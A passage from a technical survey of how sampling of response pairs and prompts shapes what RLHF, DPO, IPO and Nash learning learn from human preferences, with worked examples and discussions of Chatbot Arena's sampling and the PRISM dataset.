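The combined model reflects a compromise that no annotator was asked to make. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried only one mixture, so their experiment doesn't show whether the compromise would change with the proportions, but the derivation above implies that it would.

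They also offer a way to detect the problem. Their method predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score, then measures how much of the variation the response explains. In one version, the figure was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture. A developer could notice such a drop without any record of which criterion applied to which comparison.

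### Why the scores follow average win rates

Training still produces scores when no scores can fit every pair. If each response has its own score and both responses in a pair are drawn independently from μ, the learned scores rank responses by their Borda scores, as they do in DPO. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought this result to RLHF for pairs drawn uniformly. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof for any μ and trace the central equation back to Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry.

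Write P(y ≻ z) for the share of people who prefer y to z. For one prompt, the expected loss is

L = −Σ μ(y)μ(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. The score r(y) appears both in the terms where y wins and in those where it loses. Collecting them, and using P(z ≻ y) = 1 − P(y ≻ z), gives the derivative

∂L/∂r(y) = μ(y) Σ μ(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)]

where the sum now runs over opponents z. At the minimum this is zero for every response, so

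Σ μ(z) P(y ≻ z) = Σ μ(z) σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is the Borda score of y, counting a comparison of y with itself as a tie. The right side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict for y. The fitted scores therefore match each response's average win rate, even when their predictions for individual pairs are wrong. The right side is also the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

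This limits how sampling can change the ranking. If y does at least as well as y′ against every opponent, no choice of μ can put y′ ahead. Two responses can swap places only if each has some advantage over the other, such as winning head to head or doing better against a third response. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that even when people disagree, the fitted scores rank responses by average utility if people's deviations from that average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. Their proof compares win rates one opponent at a time, so it also works for an uneven μ.

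It is unclear how often real preferences have a stable order. Chen and colleagues used human ratings from the HelpSteer dataset to build small tables of preferences among four responses to a prompt. After filtering, 4,924 tables had an order that sampling could not change and 118 had cycles. However, the tables don't directly measure what people prefer, because the researchers picked a rated quality at random for each pair and used a formula to turn the difference in ratings into a preference probability.

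The Borda result also requires every response to face the same mix of opponents. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves the equivalence when every pair is compared the same number of times, and warns that it may fail otherwise. Drawing responses independently from an uneven μ still meets the requirement, because every response faces the same uneven mix. Matching strong responses with other strong ones violates it, and a good response can then have a mediocre win rate.

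*Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (2025) reports simulations of this kind, in which simple win rates ranked the items badly. A model related to Bradley–Terry did best in the one scenario that satisfied its assumptions. A fitted model can adjust for the strength of the items each item is compared with, but only if it describes people's choices correctly, so choosing which pairs to compare is itself a design decision.

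### Two groups and three responses

The following example has two groups of annotators and three responses, a, b and c. Group 1 supplies a share w of the comparisons and ranks the responses a, b, c. Group 2 supplies the rest and ranks them b, c, a. Everyone chooses consistently. The preferences in the combined data are

P(a ≻ b) = w, P(a ≻ c) = w, P(b ≻ c) = 1

The developer draws c with probability t and draws a and b with probability (1 − t)/2 each. The Borda scores are

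B(a) = ½ × (1 − t)/2 + w(1 − t)/2 + wt

B(b) = (1 − w)(1 − t)/2 + ½ × (1 − t)/2 + t

B(c) = (1 − w)(1 − t)/2 + ½t

In the first line, a ties with itself, and it wins a share w of its comparisons with b and with c. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

B(a) − B(b) = w − (1 + t)/2

Response c can never come first, because b always has a higher Borda score. Response a therefore gets the top score only if w exceeds (1 + t)/2. If c hardly ever appears, group 1 needs just over half of the comparisons to get its favourite. Under uniform sampling (t = 1/3) it needs more than two thirds, and if c makes up 60% of the draws it needs more than 80%.

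With w = 0.6, the scores are as follows.

| Probability of drawing c | Borda score of a | Borda score of b | Borda score of c | Top response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.555 | 0.505 | 0.230 | a |
| 0.20 | 0.560 | 0.560 | 0.260 | Tie between a and b |
| 0.33 (uniform) | 0.567 | 0.633 | 0.300 | b |
| 0.60 | 0.580 | 0.780 | 0.380 | b |

Response b wins under uniform sampling, but a wins once the probability of sampling c falls below 0.2. The annotators' preferences stay the same, and so does group 1's 60% share of the comparisons. Response c affects the result even though everyone ranks it below b, because b wins every comparison with c, while a wins only 60% of its comparisons with c.

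The fitted probabilities show where the errors go. They come from solving the condition that matches average win rates.

| Pair | True preference | Predicted under uniform sampling | Predicted when c has probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 42% | 55% |
| a over c | 60% | 78% | 82% |
| b over c | 100% | 82% | 78% |

Under uniform sampling, each pair makes up a third of the comparisons between different responses, and each prediction is wrong by about 18 points. When c is rare, 69% of these comparisons are between a and b. The model's error on that pair falls to 5 points, but its errors on the other two pairs grow to 22 points.

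Halpern and colleagues warn that later training can turn even a small gap in scores into a large shift in probability if the language model is free to move far from its starting point. DPO multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their scores. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of b against a by about 21 under uniform sampling, but it multiplies the odds of a against b by about 8 when c is drawn only a tenth of the time.

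Which response ought to win is not a purely mathematical question. A majority prefers a to each alternative, whereas b is nobody's last choice. A developer who wants the majority's favourite to win could replace the labels on each pair with the majority's verdict before training. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this, and that it leads to a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats by majority. In this example, a would win at every value of t, but the 40% of comparisons from group 2 would have no effect on the result.

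Sometimes a tiny change in sampling changes which response DPO prefers. In Shirali and colleagues' example, one type of user gives the first response a reward of 6 and the second a reward of 1, while the other type gives them 3 and 9. They then add a third response worth 4 to both types. Raising the third response's sampling probability from 0.02 to 0.04 moves DPO's preference from the second response to the first. The two responses are nearly tied, though, with Borda scores that differ by about a tenth of a percentage point or less, so chance would decide their order anyway in a dataset of ordinary size.

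Gölz and colleagues construct a much more damaging case. A small minority strongly favours b, while the majority mildly prefers a to b and likes c best. The dataset includes c far more often than the other two, so nearly all the evidence about a and b comes from their comparisons with c. They set the size of the minority so that b does slightly better against c than a does, although a has a much higher average utility. The fitted scores match the frequent comparisons with c but not the rare ones between a and b, so they rank b above a. If the starting model almost never produces c, and training has to keep the model close to where it started, the developer can effectively choose only between a and b, which the scores rank wrongly. The loss of average utility grows exponentially with how consistently people choose. This result depends on a large mismatch between the responses in the dataset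 and those the model tends to write.

### A reversed order without any disagreement

Gopalan and colleagues show that sampling can reverse an order even if all annotators share one reward function. Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with these rewards, and the supply of comparisons is unlimited. The only defect is in the language model, which has a single adjustable number θ. It gives the three responses probabilities proportional to

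e^θ, e^(−θ), 1

and starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising the probability of the first response necessarily lowers that of the second, which is the best one.

DPO computes a response's score from how far its probability has moved. Relative to the third response, the first has a score of βθ and the second a score of −βθ. The true differences are 1 and 2, and no value of θ fits them because βθ and −βθ cannot both be positive. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO makes θ positive to get that pair right. The model then favours the first response over the second, although annotators prefer the second.

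The counts needn't be extremely unbalanced. Write n₁₃ for the number of comparisons between the first and third responses, and so on. At θ = 0 the model predicts 50% for every pair, and the slope of the loss shows which way training will move. It moves in the wrong direction when

0.231 n₁₃ > 0.381 n₂₃ + 0.462 n₁₂

The first two coefficients are the true preferences (73.1% and 88.1%) minus one half. The third is twice 0.231, because θ changes the difference between the first two responses twice as fast. If the other two pairs are equally common, the order reverses once more than about 65% of the comparisons are between the first and third responses.

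With β = 1 and equal counts, DPO raises the probability of the best response from 33% to 48% and the average reward from 2 to 2.17. If 80% of the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO instead lowers the probability of the best response to 24% and the average reward to 1.91, making the model worse than it was before training.

A separate reward model with its own score for each response would recover the rewards from either dataset. Ordinary RLHF would then move θ in the right direction, because the language model's limits would no longer interfere with learning the rewards. This advantage disappears if the reward model is also too limited to represent what people want.

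Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a method that adds an adjustable correction to each response's score during training. These corrections can account for preferences that the language model cannot represent. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled comparisons, and tested how often it favoured the better response in a separate benchmark. Accuracy rose by 32.4% relative to the starting model with AuxDPO, compared with 14.3% with ordinary DPO. This suggests that limited capacity affects real language models as well as one-parameter examples. The evidence about sampling is only indirect, because the experiment compared training methods and did not vary how often each kind of pair appeared.

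## Which responses are compared with which

The examples so far rest on assumptions about how often each response appears. In practice, the procedure that generates and pairs responses determines those frequencies. Annotators can't choose a response they aren't shown, and how good a response looks can depend on which responses it is usually compared with.

### Four ways to make a pair

The simplest procedure is to draw two responses independently from one model. Suppose the model answers a bereaved user with a secular message 90% of the time and a religious one 10% of the time. Then 81% of pairs contain two secular messages and 1% contain two religious ones. Only the remaining 18%, which contain one of each, can show which kind people prefer.

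Drawing responses from several models adds variety, but if the pool includes five versions of one model, that model's style will tend to be overrepresented. PRISM, an open preference dataset, drew the first replies in each conversation from a pool of 21 models. The annotator's preference among those replies determined which model produced all later candidates in the conversation.

A developer can also generate several responses, score them with an existing reward model, and pair the best with the worst. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of four are 2.06 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.13 for a random pair. Annotators will find these choices easier, but they never see the responses scored in between. The reward model's biases also affect the data. If it gives longer responses higher scores, most pairs will contain a long response and a short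 one.

Finally, the developer can pick pairs whose outcome the current reward model can't predict. This over-samples pairs in which neither response is clearly preferred, either because everyone finds the two equally good or because people disagree strongly.

Pairing the best with the worst, or seeking out unpredictable pairs, also breaks the link between fitted scores and Borda scores.

### Candidates that are too alike

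*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tests whether independent draws give annotators enough to choose from. The researchers first surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four responses to each: a default one from Llama-3.3-70B, a balanced one, and two that leaned towards opposite values, such as secular and traditional, or self-expression and survival (economic and physical security). In every country, people's choices varied widely.

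The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the responses leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and the models' range covered only 41% of participants' scores. Four responses sampled independently from the same model included at least one traditional response 15% of the time and at least one survival response 30% of the time. Increasing the randomness of word choice did not reliably help.

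If every prompt were alike, 15% coverage would mean that about 4% of single responses were traditional, and a developer would need about 23 independent draws to have a 60% chance of getting one. The researchers reached 60% coverage with four responses by asking one model to write all four together and make them represent diverse values. This also raised coverage of survival values to 53%. They call this method negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

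To see whether this matters for training, they built three datasets with PRISM's prompts but different candidate responses. One used independent draws from a single Llama model, one used PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and one used responses that a single Llama model had written together. An AI judge labelled every pair by a chosen value, for example by always picking the more traditional response. The researchers then trained Llama models on these labels and used the same judge to measure how often the trained model expressed the value better than the original. This win rate stayed close to 50% with independent draws, whether from one model or 21, but rose to around 70–90% with the jointly written responses.

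Because the prompts and the judge stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the choice of candidates can limit what a model learns. It is weaker evidence about learning from real people, who don't apply one value consistently to every pair. The judge also made mistakes. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, it was right 85.8% of the time for secular against traditional values and 78.3% for self-expression against survival.

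Negatively correlated sampling also over-samples responses that the model would rarely write unprompted. That helps a developer discover disagreement, but it's less useful for learning which of the model's usual responses people prefer. The researchers built the Community Alignment dataset with this method, but its opening turns offer one default response from Llama alongside three jointly written ones.

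### When one response dominates the data

A dataset can contain varied responses and still mislead if one appears far too often. The previous section outlined such a case, from Theorem 6 of Gölz and colleagues. Setting β, the consistency of users' choices, to 5 gives the following utilities.

| Response | Minority (6.3% of users) | Majority (93.7%) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.2 | 0.187 |
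| b | 1 | 0 | 0.063 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.937 |

Users prefer a to b 68.5% of the time, but b beats c more often than a does (6.9% of the time versus 4.8%). The majority nearly always choose c, so their mild preference for a over b hardly shows in these comparisons. They pick a over c 1.8% of the time and b over c 0.7% of the time. The minority pick b over c 99.3% of the time but are indifferent between a and c.

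If c makes up more than about 90% of the draws, with a and b sharing the rest equally, b gets a higher fitted score than a. This does no harm if the model can learn to write c, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. But if the trained model has to stay close to a starting model that almost never writes c, RLHF chooses b, although a would give users three times as much utility on average.

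At β = 10 the loss grows to a factor of about 220, but c must then appear about 3,100 times as often as a or b, so the largest losses need an extremely lopsided dataset. Gölz and colleagues point out that many near-copies of one response have the same effect as a single frequently sampled c, even if the developer samples every text equally often. A large stock of similar replies from another model could produce this pattern.

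Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the pairs come from the starting model. They know only that the loss can still approach a factor of β when β is large.

### Chains of neighbouring responses

Gölz and colleagues prove in Theorem 9 that RLHF's loss has no upper limit when the developer does not draw response pairs independently, no matter how consistently people choose.

The proof uses three equally common types of user and a chain of responses. The first response gives each type a utility of one third. Each new response reduces to zero the utility of the type that liked the previous response most, and raises the utility of each of the other two by slightly less than half the amount lost. Two types gain and one loses, so the new response narrowly wins the vote, but average utility falls. With β = 5, the first four responses are as follows.

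| Response | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average utility | Win rate against the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | – |
| Second | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| Third | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| Fourth | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.265 | 55.0% |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between neighbouring responses. The Bradley–Terry model fits all of these win rates by giving each response a higher score than the last. It then predicts that 58% of users prefer the fourth response to the first, but only 44% do. The dataset contains too few direct comparisons of the two to correct the mistake. As the chain gets longer, the top-scoring response's average utility approaches zero.

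A company that tested each new version of a model only against the previous one would collect data with this structure. The danger builds up slowly, though. Even in the proof, where every step goes in the worst direction, average utility has fallen by only a fifth after three steps. Occasionally comparing new versions with much older ones could detect the problem with little extra effort.

### What Nash learning guarantees

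Nash learning from human feedback is a method for finding a model that no permitted rival beats on average, without giving each response a score. Gölz and colleagues prove in Theorem 7 that the method limits the loss of average utility for any distribution of pairs.

Write U(x) for the average utility of model x. The curve of the logistic function lies between straight lines, which gives

win rate of x over y − ½ ≤ β(L × U(x) − ℓ × U(y)), with L = ¼ and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β

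Let x be the trained model and y the permitted model with the highest average utility. Since x wins against y at least half the time, the left side is at least zero, so U(y)/U(x) is at most L/ℓ. This bound is 2.53 at β = 5, which no method can beat with one comparison per user.

The argument uses the win rate of each pair, but not how often the pair appears. In the example for Theorem 6, Nash learning would compare a with b directly and choose a. Sampling affects only how precisely the developer knows each win rate.

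That precision can be hard to reach. If two responses each make up 1% of independent draws, they are paired on average once in 5,000 comparisons. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons would contain about 20 between them, enough to estimate their win rate to within roughly 11 percentage points either way. If a pair never appears, the guarantee doesn't apply. The theorem also covers only one prompt at a time. In a real dataset with one or two comparisons per prompt, a model has to infer the win rates from other prompts, and the theorem doesn't cover errors in that inference.

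Even with perfect data, a model can meet the guarantee with less than half the achievable average utility, and the comparison is only with models equally close to the starting point. The guarantee also covers only average utility. In the example for Theorem 6, choosing *a* leaves the minority with no utility.

### Sampling from the model in training

Developers often want comparisons between their own current model's responses. Chen and colleagues study what this does in identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. For one prompt, let P be the table of true preferences, in which Pᵢⱼ is the share of people who prefer response i to j. Let μ be the sampling distribution and π the policy, meaning the probabilities with which the model gives each response. IPO maximises

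average win rate of π against μ − (1/β) × KL(π‖π_ref)

A larger β here lets the model move further from the starting policy π_ref, which is the opposite of its effect in DPO. Setting the derivative to zero for each response gives

π ∝ π_ref × softmax(βPμ)

The entries of Pμ are the Borda scores. The softmax raises e to the power of β times each score and rescales the results to sum to 1. IPO therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by e raised to β times the gap in their Borda scores.

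Some preference tables have a majority favourite, a response that beats every other by majority. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed μ ranks the favourite first in every such table. For any particular table, however, some μ does. A μ that samples the favourite very often works, because each rival's Borda score then depends mostly on its losses to the favourite. But the developer would first have to know or estimate which response is the favourite.

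Sampling can also change how strongly the model favours a response without changing how it ranks the responses. Suppose preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with scores of 1 for the best response, 0 for a good alternative and −4 for a poor one. With β = 10 and a starting policy that gives all three equal probability, IPO gives the following results.

| Share of draws: best, good, poor | Gap in Borda scores between best and good | Odds of best against good |
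|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.055 | 1.7 to 1 |
| One third each | 0.158 | 4.8 to 1 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.209 | 8.1 to 1 |

Both good responses beat the poor one almost every time, so comparisons with it barely separate them. A well-trained model rarely writes the poor response, so sampling from that model produces more comparisons between good responses and widens the gap. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for preferences whose ranking of responses does not depend on how the responses are sampled, under a further condition that holds when a few good responses are much better than a long tail of poor ones. DPO would learn the same scores from all three mixes, because the preferences in this example follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

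The effect can build up if the developer repeats the process. Chen and colleagues describe each round with two numbers between 0 and 1. λ is the share of sampling that comes from the current model instead of a fixed source, and α measures how far the reference policy follows the current model instead of staying at the original one.

If 55% of people prefer one of two responses and β = 4, the gap in Borda scores is 0.05 whatever the sampling mix, so each round adds 0.2 to the preferred response's log-odds. If the developer always returns to an original model that writes both equally often (α = 0), the trained model gives the preferred response 55% of the time, which happens to match people's preferences. With α = 0.9, its share climbs towards 88%. With α = 1, it reaches 99.3% after 25 rounds and continues towards 100%, so a slight majority preference almost eliminates the other response. Chen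 and colleagues prove that this collapse happens for any preferences with a strict, stable order when α = 1. For smaller α, a larger βλ/(1 − α) makes the final model more concentrated.

If preferences form a cycle, the model may never settle. When response a is common, whichever response beats a wins most of its comparisons and becomes common in the next round. That favours the response that beats it, and so on. For three responses in an even cycle, with each majority at ½ + m, the balanced policy becomes unstable when

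α² + m²β²λ²/3 > 1

With 70% majorities (m = 0.2), this happens once βλ exceeds 8.7 if α = 0, or 3.8 if α = 0.9. It always happens at α = 1. Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees a stable result for any preferences. In practice, meeting this condition means taking smaller steps, mixing in responses from a fixed source, and staying closer to the original reference model.

They tested these predictions by running 3,000 rounds on each of their HelpSteer tables, both the cyclic ones and those with a stable order. One cyclic table oscillated with α = 0.9 and βλ = 0.4, and with α = 0.45 and βλ = 8, but settled with α = 0.45 and βλ = 0.4. Across the cyclic tables, oscillations grew on average as either α or βλ rose, though tables differed a lot. Across the stable ones, raising either parameter pushed the policy towards a single response.

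These calculations did not involve a language model. They show that the theory applies beyond textbook cycles, but not how many rounds a real model would take to collapse. A real developer would also collect finite data and might stop after a few rounds.

### Who meets whom on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where visitors write a prompt, see responses from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site picks the two models, and it changes its sampling weights as models join and leave, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and ranks the language models by score.

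The founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), presented an algorithm for sampling models efficiently. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report that the algorithm gave priority to pairs with few votes or uncertain results, but that the site no longer appeared to follow it. In about 5,800 battles they collected between January and March 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI reached 34% of a day's battles. The highest daily share for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Daily maximums from such a small sample exaggerate the usual rates, and companies with more models had more chances to record a high one, but these effects are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

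Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, "to improve the user experience". This is a reasonable goal for a website, but it differs from measuring every model equally well. The sampling rate also affects who gets data, because companies can collect the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) shared 29.7%.

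Removing models also changes which models are compared with each other. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing without notice, while the official list of retired models had 47. They simulated the effect of removal with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second. Comparisons began mostly with the first kind and shifted towards the second. Removing D halfway through changed the final ranking, partly because B kept its early wins over D and avoided the later losses.

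Another dispute is over companies that test several versions privately and publish only one. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. A company that publishes the highest of many noisy scores will tend to publish a lucky one. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena answered, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, but a company could still exploit luck of this size. Arena estimated the gain from publishing only the best version at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks as new votes arrive. It also objected that a simulation showing much larger gains used an arbitrary spread of scores. That objection seems right, though both sides have an interest in the outcome. Arena runs the leaderboard,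 and several of its critics work for Cohere, which competes on it.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older version of the rules, promised a public list of retired models from June 2025. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 a score from private testing has carried a "preliminary" tag until the model receives enough new votes after release. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require at least one public model in every battle and two in at least 20% of battles. Public models typically have equal chances of appearing, but Arena adjusts these for the leaderboard's integrity and the user's experience. The version of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gave extra sampling of new and leading models as examples.

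In May 2026, Arena also began to count votes from the 10% of ordinary one-model chats that it had been turning into battles between two random models. A model had an advantage in these battles if it came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat, so Arena added a correction to its Bradley–Terry fit.

According to Arena's current rules, reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. If Arena weights each vote by the inverse of that pair's sampling probability, the fitted scores approximate those it would get by sampling all pairs equally often. This would address much of Gölz and colleagues' concern about the site's extra sampling of new and top models. Their results limit the loss of average utility to the square of the Nash limit (about 6.4 at β = 5) when pairs are sampled evenly, but the loss can be unlimited when pairs are linked.

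"Unbiased" here means unbiased for a particular mix of opponents. Each listed model counts equally in that mix, so a company that lists five similar versions makes their style more common among the opponents. Reweighting also can't supply votes comparing two models that were never on the site at the same time.

### The price of choosing informative pairs

Singh and colleagues want Arena to return to choosing pairs by uncertainty, which would reduce both favouritism and the number of votes needed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one comparison gives p(1 − p) units of information about the difference between two scores, where p is the chance that the first response wins. This is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.0475 for one that goes the same way 95% of the time, so one even contest gives about as much information as five lopsided ones. Choosing uncertain pairs would also help with the population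 in Theorem 6. The contest between a and b is the least predictable of the three, and more comparisons between them would show that users prefer a.

Comparing only pairs with unpredictable outcomes can also make things worse. In the previous section's example with two groups, 60% of annotators prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and everyone prefers b to c. This rule would never compare b with c, so the fitted scores would put a first, with b and c tied, although nobody prefers c to b. Uniform sampling would compare all three pairs and put b first.

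A better rule would select pairs whose win rates the developer doesn't yet know well. After 100 people have all chosen b over c, another comparison of that pair adds little information. If people are evenly divided on a pair, each new choice is still unpredictable after 10,000 comparisons, but by then the developer knows the win rate precisely. A reward model's prediction of 50% doesn't distinguish a lack of data from general indifference or a deep split.

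A developer can keep most of the savings by choosing 80% of the pairs for how informative they are, drawing the other 20% uniformly at random, and recording every pair's chance of selection. Each pair then has at least a fifth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, so reweighting the data to match uniform sampling never requires a weight above 5. The random pairs can also serve as a test set that doesn't depend on the reward model's uncertainty. However, a fifth of the budget then goes to comparisons that are less informative on average.

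## Which prompts are asked and who writes them

Annotators compare responses only to the prompts in the dataset, so the choice of prompts determines which questions their judgments cover. It can also determine whose judgments are collected on each topic. If users judge the replies to their own prompts, for example, the data may include views on medical replies only from people who ask about medicine.

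### Where prompts come from

Developers take prompts from product logs, ask annotators to write them, use a list drawn up by researchers, or generate them with a language model.

Logs come closest to real use, but they represent only some of a product's current users. OpenAI's published usage statistics leave out users who opted out of sharing messages for training, people who gave an age under 18, deleted conversations, banned accounts and enterprise accounts, according to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*. Training prompts from the same logs would presumably have similar gaps. Pooling logs from several products can also misrepresent how much each is used. One analysis in *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of real chatbot conversations, covers 101,989 conversations with ChatGPT and 946 with Claude. A random draw from that pool would pick about 108 ChatGPT conversations for each one with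 Claude, whatever the two products' actual shares of use.

Prompts written by annotators represent what those people ask when they are paid to ask. They can fill gaps in the logs, as they did for InstructGPT, but the wording of the instructions affects which topics annotators choose. A list written by researchers reflects their view of which questions matter. It can include rare but serious cases, and many annotators can judge the same prompt, which makes it easier to compare groups.

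Synthetic prompts, which a language model writes, do not represent any group of people. Their mix depends on the model's training and the developer's instructions. They cost little to produce, and a developer can request any topic, but thousands of them may cover a narrow range if they are as similar to one another as the independently sampled responses in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

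### Counting prompts and counting people

Suppose a product has 1,000 users. The 100 heavy users write 54 prompts each and the 900 light users write 4 each, so 10% of the users write 60% of the 9,000 prompts. In a random sample of prompts, each prompt is equally likely to be included, but a heavy user has 13.5 times the expected weight of a light user. As in the earlier example of terse replies, this changes the result if users judge the replies to their own prompts and heavy users want different replies from light users.

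To give each user one vote, the developer can weight each prompt by

wᵢ = M/(N × mᵢ)

where M is the total number of prompts, N is the number of users, and mᵢ is the number of prompts that user i wrote. A heavy user's prompt gets a weight of 9,000/(1,000 × 54) ≈ 0.17 and a light user's prompt gets 9,000/(1,000 × 4) = 2.25. The heavy users' share of the total weight falls to 10%, though estimates become less precise because fewer prompts carry most of the weight.

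Drawing users at random and then taking one prompt from each gives the same balance without weights. A cap on prompts per user is cruder. InstructGPT's cap of 200 would change nothing here, because no user writes more than 54. A cap of 10 would reduce the heavy users' share to 22%, and only a cap of 4 or less would bring it to 10%.

All these methods require the developer to know which prompts came from the same person. For its usage statistics, OpenAI separates messages from accounts before classifying them, which protects privacy but prevents it from computing weights per user afterwards. A developer could avoid this problem by calculating the weights, or drawing one prompt per user, before removing the identifiers.

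The choice of unit also affects OpenAI's statistics. Its 2025 study drew conversations at random and took one message from each. The company later began drawing messages directly, and it reports that some of the published shares changed as a result. A conversation with 40 messages now counts 40 times as much as a conversation with one. Neither method counts users equally. Samples of messages also give more weight to established users, since people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

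A developer who wants to improve the average response should weight each prompt equally, rather than each user, because heavy users receive most of the responses. And if separate annotators judge the responses, as they did for InstructGPT, reweighting users changes the mix of prompts but gives users no say in which responses are better.

### What PRISM's participants asked about

How heavily a dataset weights each prompt writer would matter less if everyone asked about the same things. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) examined whether they do by asking 1,500 participants from 75 countries to hold six conversations each with language models. Two could be about anything, two were meant to be about something that mattered to the participant or represented their values, and two about something controversial in their community, culture or country. Since everyone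 had the same quota, each participant has roughly equal weight in a count of PRISM's prompts.

The researchers analysed only the 8,011 opening prompts, because later messages depend on the model's replies. A language model converted each prompt into a list of 768 numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings had similar numbers. A second program compressed each list to 20 numbers, and a third searched for dense groups of at least 80 prompts. This produced 22 topics, with roughly 30% of the prompts left outside any topic. GPT-4 Turbo proposed names for the topics, which the researchers checked.

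To see who wrote about what, they calculated an over-representation factor for each group g and topic t:

factor = (share of the prompts on topic t that group g wrote) / (group g's share of the sample)

A factor of 1 means that the group raised the topic in proportion to its share of the sample. Women made up 48% of the sample and wrote 168 of the 286 prompts on gender and LGBTQ+ issues, or 59%, so their factor is about 1.2. Non-binary people wrote only 14 of these prompts but made up just 2% of the sample, so their factor is about 2.4.

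The factor can't separate the effects of overlapping characteristics, such as age and religion. The researchers therefore ran a regression for each topic to estimate how the chance of raising it varied with gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity, religion and type of conversation. Each coefficient is the difference in probability between one group and a reference group, such as women compared with men, when the other characteristics are the same.

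Of the 638 coefficients for identity, 73 were significant at the 99% level, compared with about six expected by chance. People aged 55 and over were more likely than those under 25 to ask about elections and travel, and less likely to ask about relationships and finding a job. Black participants asked about climate change less than white participants did, and people from almost every other region asked about abortion less than Americans did. The regression could not separate the effects of some characteristics. For example, 94% of the participants from the Middle East came from Israel, so their interest in the Israel–Palestine conflict could reflect nationality, religion or ethnicity.

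The instructions had a much clearer effect. By subtraction, 37 of the 44 coefficients for conversation type were significant, and climate change was the only topic with no significant link to the instructions. Unguided conversations tended towards popular culture, recipes and travel, while asking for controversy produced more prompts about abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict. Part of this contrast arises because each type of conversation supplied about a third of the data, so its effects are easier to detect than those of a small ethnic or religious group.

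On average, the regressions explained 3% of the variation in whether a prompt fell under a given topic. This measure is nearly always low for rare events, even when groups differ substantially. If half the participants raised a topic in 3% of their prompts and the other half in 1%, group membership would explain about 0.5% of the variation, yet the first group would write three quarters of the prompts on that topic.

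Kirk and colleagues also found 273 sets of nearly identical prompts by different people, with an average of 3.8 prompts in each. In 84% of these sets, the people who wrote the prompts were at least as diverse as expected from a random sample. Fourteen people asked whether God exists, and half of them were religious. But the prompts about gun laws came mostly from white Americans, and those about indigenous treaties came only from Australia and New Zealand. The sets show that people from different backgrounds can ask the same question, but they contain only about 13% of the opening prompts and provide little evidence about the rest.

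### How annotators' prompts differ from everyday use

Eleven of PRISM's 22 topics concern religion, politics, war or disputed moral and social questions. Together they account for 2,367 prompts, or 30% of the total. The most common three-word phrase in participants' messages was "do you think".

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a representative sample of conversations and found that nearly 80% were for practical guidance, information-seeking or writing. More than 70% of use was unrelated to work. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that the same three categories still led in August 2026, while creating and analysing images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages. At work, people were more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task as they were outside work.

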